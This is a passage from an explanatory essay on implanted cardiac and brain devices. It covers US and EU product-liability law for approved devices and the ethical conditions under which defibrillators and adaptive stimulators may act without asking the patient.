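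Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients after a series of device failures, and meant it to override only the states' own approval systems. The law provides no federal compensation to replace the lawsuits. She also pointed out that new drugs go through an approval process at least as rigorous as the one for devices, yet courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue over them. Her objection seems strongest for rare faults, which an approval trial with a few hundred patients can easily miss.

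A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, which relies on a state duty that matches a federal requirement. For example, a patient can recover damages under state law if the manufacturer built a lead differently from the approved design. The ruling also does not normally prevent a malpractice claim against a doctor or hospital. The woman on the stairs could therefore sue her clinic over a poor setting, but probably not the manufacturer over an algorithm that worked as the FDA had approved it. This may lead patients to blame the clinic even when the design was the main cause.

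Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis ICD leads in 2007 because too many of them fractured, which could cause unnecessary shocks. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on *Riegel* to uphold the dismissal of patients' claims. Medtronic still agreed that year to pay $268 million to settle lawsuits over the leads.

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened *Riegel* in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about cancer warnings on a weedkiller. The court relied on *Riegel* to interpret a clause it called "materially identical" to the one for medical devices. The plaintiff argued that the regulator could change its position in light of new evidence. The court replied that the FDA's power to withdraw approval had not stopped the court from barring the claims in *Riegel*. That reply makes it harder for patients to argue that a fault discovered after approval should expose the manufacturer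 to liability.

In *Riegel*, the court declined to decide whether the couple had a parallel claim, but it stated plainly that states may provide damages for violations of FDA rules. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that defends manufacturers, therefore goes too far when it argues that *Durnell* also weakens parallel claims because a footnote says the court never considered them in *Riegel*.

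Lower courts still reach different results. Hudson, a defence lawyer, reports that in April 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed the remaining claims over the death of a man who used an insulin pump. In a case about an approved cochlear implant, most claims failed but three negligence claims survived, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*. In May, a Maryland court ruled against the manufacturer of another approved device, a decision that Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* criticises.

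### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU does not protect manufacturers in this way. A company can be liable for a defective device even if a notified body certified it, and the patient does not have to prove carelessness, only a defect, damage and a link between them. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules:

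| Subject | 1985 directive | New directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Not mentioned | A product, including AI and updates |
| Evidence held by the manufacturer | Left to national law | A court can order disclosure if the claim is plausible |
| Proof of a defect | The patient must prove it | The court must presume it in some cases |
| Psychological harm | Not mentioned | Covered if medically recognised |
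| Final deadline for claims | 10 years | 10 years, or up to 25 if an injury emerges late |

A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the device breaches mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely. The manufacturer can try to prove that the device was not defective.

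These rules could help the woman on the stairs a good deal, especially if a learned model had triggered the shock. She could ask for the software version, its test results and its error rate in other patients, though trade secrets would be protected. Post-traumatic stress disorder would count as damage if she developed it. But a wrong shock would not automatically prove a defect. The manufacturer could argue that every ICD makes some errors and that patients cannot expect perfection. In most member states it could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

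A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under its control. This covers harmful updates and failure to provide updates needed for safety.

The EU's Court of Justice had already favoured patients in a 2015 case about pacemakers and ICDs that Guidant had sold in Germany. It ruled that if a model has a potential defect, a court may treat every device of that model as defective without proof that the particular device has the fault. The manufacturer may also have to pay for replacement surgery if the patient needs it. This helps patients who would otherwise have to wait for their device to miss an episode of VF.

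The directive does not cover a clinic's mistakes. A patient whose clinic programmed her ICD badly still has to rely on national negligence law, and usually has to prove that the clinic was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

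## When is it right to let a device act without asking?

A device may act without asking if asking is impossible or would do the patient more harm than good, the patient has agreed to that kind of action, and the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Somebody must also be able to stop the device later and check what it did. A shock for ventricular fibrillation (VF) easily meets this standard. A shock for ventricular tachycardia (VT) in an awake patient sometimes meets it, and preventive pacing based on a forecast does not yet. Self-adjusting brain stimulators can meet it when they treat movement, but their effects on mood are harder to justify because the patient may not notice them.

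### Six candidate conditions

Six conditions might each seem necessary before a device acts first:

1. There is no time to ask.
2. The patient probably cannot answer.
3. The patient agreed to this kind of act beforehand.
4. A wrong act costs much less than a missed one.
5. Someone can switch the device off.
6. Each act leaves a record.

Lack of time is a good reason for a device not to ask, but it is not the only one. A pacemaker may pace a slow heart tens of thousands of times a day, and no patient would want to approve each pulse. Lack of time is also partly a design choice. If a device treats a slow VT after 2.5 seconds instead of waiting a minute, it has no time to ask, but only because somebody set it that way.

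It can be right for a device to act without asking even when the patient could still answer. Someone who will faint in four seconds could say yes or no, but could hardly think about the question. Inability to answer is also not enough by itself, because doctors can delay a non-urgent operation until an unconscious patient wakes up. An ICD cannot sense whether the patient is conscious, so it can only treat certain rhythms as though the patient had fainted, and sometimes that is wrong.

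Prior agreement is necessary for an implant, though not for every emergency treatment. A passer-by may use a public defibrillator on a stranger because nobody had a chance to ask, but a clinic can ask before it implants a device. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, consider self-adjusting implants, which replace the patient's judgement with an algorithm's. They ask whether her consent alone always makes this more respectful of her than a well-meaning person taking over the decision without her consent. The question is most troubling when the consent was vague, since a patient who agrees to whatever the device decides doesn't know which decisions she has given up.

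A large difference in harm between a missed treatment and an unneeded one is not strictly necessary. If the two did equal harm, the threshold rule for shocks would still allow the device to act whenever the chance that the patient needed treatment was above 50%. The difference matters because it lets a device act when the need for treatment is less certain, as an ICD often has to. However, one patient may bear the harm while another gets the benefit. Someone with a broken lead may receive ten painful shocks from a type of device that saves other people's lives. The best reply is that both patients accepted the same risk beforehand, so the condition about harm depends on the quality of their agreement.

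A device should act without asking only if it can be switched off, because otherwise patients could not withdraw their agreement. The off switch doesn't have to work within seconds, and during VF an instant one would mainly be a danger. But it doesn't protect patients if nobody who can use it is ever there, and many people with ICDs die with the shocks still turned on.

Whether a single act is right does not depend on whether the device keeps a record of it. A shock that ends VF, for example, is justified even if the device then loses the electrogram. But continuing to use a device is justified only if it keeps records, because without them nobody could find a broken lead or a poor setting before it caused the next wrong shock. Records are harder to keep for a device that adjusts itself all day, because it may store only averages, which can hide a single harmful adjustment.

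### Shocks for VF and for VT in an awake patient

The four cases meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Condition | Shock for VF | Shock for VT, patient awake | Preventive pacing on a forecast | Self-adjusting brain stimulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No time to ask | Yes | Sometimes | Only for forecasts seconds ahead | Depends on how fast it adjusts |
| Patient cannot answer | Yes | No | No | Usually no |
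| Agreed beforehand | Yes, if the clinic explained it | Yes, if the clinic explained it | No | For movement, less clearly for mood |
| Wrong act costs much less | Yes | Less clearly | Doubtful | No, both usually cost little |
| Someone can switch it off | Yes | Yes, but seldom during the VT | Yes | Yes, but a change in mood may affect the decision |
| Leaves a record | Yes | Yes | Of the pacing, not of its benefit | Of the stimulation, not of mood |

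A shock for VF is easy to justify because it meets all six conditions if the clinic explained the device beforehand. Rescue from VF is also the main reason people accept an ICD.

In VT, an awake patient may have time to answer. A shock can still be right, because the VT may not end by itself. But the reasons for not asking are weaker than in VF, so more depends on what the patient agreed to.

A clinic that asks patients whether they fear fainting or shocks more could also ask whether, if they were awake during ventricular tachycardia (VT), they would prefer an early shock or a longer wait with more attempts at antitachycardia pacing (ATP). The right setting also depends on the heart rate. A long wait seems reasonable at 150 beats a minute in a fairly strong heart, but at 220 many patients would faint before they could benefit from it.

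### Preventive pacing on a forecast

*Intelligent implants* raises the possibility of heart implants that adjust pacing by themselves in response to continuous measurements. Such an implant might pace the heart when its software predicts a dangerous arrhythmia.

The pulses would usually be painless, so giving them by mistake would seem to do little harm. But the benefit is also much smaller than that of a shock for VF, because the ICD could still treat the arrhythmia if it occurred. Preventing the arrhythmia would spare the patient a shock or a faint, and only rarely death.

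An implant that checked every ten seconds could also easily raise nine false alarms a day, and so pace unnecessarily more than 3,000 times a year. If it prevented one arrhythmia a year, the pacing would be worthwhile only if each unnecessary burst did less than about one three-thousandth of the harm of that arrhythmia. Pacing can itself disturb the heart's rhythm, so the harm may not be that small.

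Forecasts made weeks ahead raise fewer alarms, but they leave plenty of time for a doctor to phone the patient, so the device doesn't need to act first.

Today's ICD patients have not agreed to preventive pacing. If a randomised trial showed that it works, patients could decide whether to accept it. A device could then be justified in pacing without asking when it forecasts an arrhythmia a few seconds ahead.

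### How self-adjusting brain stimulators work

A brain implant already acts on early warning signs in a similar way. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* describes the responsive neurostimulation system, made by the US company NeuroPace. Electrodes inside the skull detect abnormal activity linked to epilepsy, and the system then stimulates the area to prevent a seizure. The FDA approved it in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two places and do not respond to drugs. Patients usually don't feel the pulses.

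As with preventive pacing, no one can tell from the record of a single stimulation whether a seizure was coming. A randomised trial instead tested whether the treatment reduced seizures overall. All 191 participants had the implant, but the investigators at first switched on stimulation in only about half. Seizures fell by about 38% with stimulation and 17% without it, so comparing seizure counts before and after the operation, without a control group, would have exaggerated the benefit.

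Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, which makes movement slow and stiff. A conventional stimulator delivers constant stimulation until somebody changes the settings. An adaptive one adjusts the strength itself, usually in response to beta activity (brain waves that repeat 13 to 30 times a second). Beta activity tends to rise when medication wears off and movement becomes harder.

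*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of adjusting stimulation in response to beta activity. With a single threshold, the device responds quickly when beta activity crosses it and can react to bursts lasting just over half a second. With two thresholds, the device adjusts stimulation over several minutes to try to keep beta activity between them. If a patient's beta activity ranges from 100 to 200 units, the single threshold would typically be 150 and the two thresholds 120 and 180.

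An adaptive brain stimulator can misread its signal, much as an ICD can. Movement or the heartbeat can distort the recording and make the stimulator increase or reduce its output at the wrong time.

Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of its adaptive stimulator on 24 February 2025, six weeks after announcing approval in the EU and the UK. Previously, according to the company, adaptive stimulation had been available to patients outside research only in Japan.

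The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial of 68 people who were already stable with constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of participants met the trial's goal with two thresholds and 79% with one. Participants met this modest goal if their daily time with good symptom control and no troublesome involuntary movements fell by less than two hours, a limit the investigators chose after the trial had begun. No serious device problems occurred during the long-term follow-up.

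Koeglsperger and colleagues show how much individual results differed. With two thresholds, 22 people had more hours of good control than with constant stimulation, but 13 had fewer. With one threshold, 13 did better and 16 did worse. About a third of the original 68 could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or had too poor a signal for it. Participants knew when they switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced what they wrote in their diaries.

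A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, followed eight people at home for two weeks with each type of stimulation. Overall well-being improved with the adaptive type, and six chose to keep it. These participants also knew which type they were receiving.

Adaptive stimulation therefore seems a reasonable option for some patients, but it is not clearly better than constant stimulation. It also shows why a device can be right to act without asking even when wrong and missed adjustments do not differ much in harm. Both usually do little harm, and the device can correct either within minutes. The device acts without asking because nobody would want to answer a question every few minutes.

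### Effects on mood that the patient may not notice

An ICD patient who is awake knows about a shock immediately and can ask the clinic what happened. A patient whose stimulator slowly changes her mood may not notice the change, or may think the feeling is her own. She then has no reason to complain, and the clinic loses its best source of information about errors.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a fictional woman, Cora, whose stimulator treats her depression automatically. She can no longer tell whether her feelings come from her or from the device. Sadness is normal at a funeral, but a device that reads only brain signals may not detect that she is at one. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* warns that continuous regulation of mood could alter a person's sense of self.

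These worries rest largely on invented cases, but stimulation can affect mood. Pugh and colleagues describe a man whose constant stimulation relieved a severe movement disorder but caused mania that doctors could not treat. While he was competent, doctors asked him to choose between continuing the stimulation in a psychiatric ward and being bedridden for the rest of his life. He chose the stimulation. Pugh and colleagues suggest this choice may have served his autonomy because avoiding life in bed mattered most to him, even though it left him unable to make later decisions well.

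The case makes it harder to rely on an off switch, because a manic patient may feel so wonderful that he refuses to have the stimulation reduced. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that personality changes after stimulation have led ethicists to ask which version of the person consented. Some argue that doctors should respect both versions.

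A binding Ulysses contract makes more sense here than for an ICD. Before the operation, the patient could say what the doctors should do if he becomes manic and refuses to have the settings changed. He could also name a relative to watch for changes in his behaviour. This would not settle every dispute, but the doctors would know what he wanted before the stimulation affected his judgement.

An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease may also change a patient's mood without detecting the change. It responds to beta activity, which Koeglsperger and colleagues write has only a limited and inconsistent relationship with mood. If the beta activity looks right, the device may continue the stimulation that is affecting the patient's mood. Clinicians look for the strength at which side effects begin and keep the stimulation below it, but a short test in the clinic could miss a mood change that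 develops over days.

### Does an earlier setting count as human control?

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Supporters of the idea want people, not computers, to remain in control of and responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Some critics of these weapons argue that an operator must approve each attack shortly before it happens. By that standard, an ICD's shocks are not under human control, because nobody approves each one before the device delivers it.

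Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that control does not have to be close in time to the act. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, and would act differently if those were different.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

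They illustrate tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. An ICD that relied on heart rate alone would have a similar flaw. It would usually be right about VT but would also treat a healthy runner whose heart beat fast enough.

An earlier setting can make the device respond to a patient's reasons. If a patient fears shocks more than fainting, the clinician can program a longer wait before a shock, and the ICD will still use that setting years later. But the device cannot detect when the patient's reasons have changed. If the patient develops terminal cancer and no longer wants to be rescued, the ICD will still shock until somebody reprograms it. Earlier settings therefore satisfy the tracking condition only if the clinic keeps them up to date.

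Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. As a result, no one both understands the weapon and takes responsibility for it. The same could happen if an ICD's engineers expected clinics to adjust the default settings, but a clinician left them unchanged because she assumed the engineers had chosen them for patients like hers.

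Being present when the device acts is not enough to give a patient control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. A LifeVest wearer who presses the buttons at every siren, as the manual instructs, is in a rather similar position. A patient who has discussed her ICD's settings with her doctor may have more control over her treatment.

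An ICD can therefore be under meaningful human control if the clinic reviews its settings and someone understands both the device and the patient. But control does not guarantee a good result, since a manufacturer that knowingly sells a faulty device also has control over it.

### Designing a device that acts first

Patients can agree only to acts that somebody can describe to them, so the device should have a fixed set of permitted acts. An ICD can pace or shock, up to a set number of attempts. An adaptive stimulator can vary the strength of stimulation between two limits. Marks, Piper and colleagues add in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems* that designers should define when automatic control may start, when it must stop and what the device does then. This is easier for a Parkinson's stimulator than for an ICD, because the stimulator can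 return to constant stimulation, which Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend whenever the signal is unreliable.

The device should usually try the **mildest effective act first**, as an ICD does when it tries ATP before a shock. Let s be the chance that pacing ends the VT, C the harm a shock does, B the harm that a prompt shock averts, and L the share of B that the delay loses if pacing fails. Ignoring any harm from the pacing itself, pacing first is better when:

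s × C > (1 − s) × L × B

If C is one hundredth of B and pacing works 70% of the time, pacing is worth trying as long as a failed attempt reduces the shock's benefit by less than about 2.3%. If pacing works only 20% of the time, the limit falls to 0.25%. An ICD that paces while it charges loses almost no time, so pacing can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to work. In true VF, pacing almost never works, so the device should shock without pacing first.

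The device should also recheck before any step it cannot undo, as many ICDs do before they deliver a shock. A brain stimulator has no single such step, but many small adjustments can add up to a large change. The clinic could limit the total change and occasionally restore the original setting to compare the patient's mood and movement under the two settings.

Designers and clinicians can also reduce how often the device has to make a hard decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, doctors can treat a patient's atrial fibrillation so that the ICD has fewer fast rhythms to misclassify, or reserve adaptive stimulation for people with a stable beta signal.

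Finally, **somebody has to review what the device did**. Marks and colleagues recommend that the device log every change in its state, and that people regularly check what it senses so they don't become complacent or lose the skill to notice errors. Patients may receive a brain stimulator young and live with it for decades, so the reviews have to continue long after the original doctor retires.

The review should include the patient's own opinion. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that nearly half of the ADAPT-PD participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer hours of good control, so the measurements may miss something that matters to patients. The first shock from an ICD is a good time to ask the patient again about the settings, because they now know what a shock feels like.
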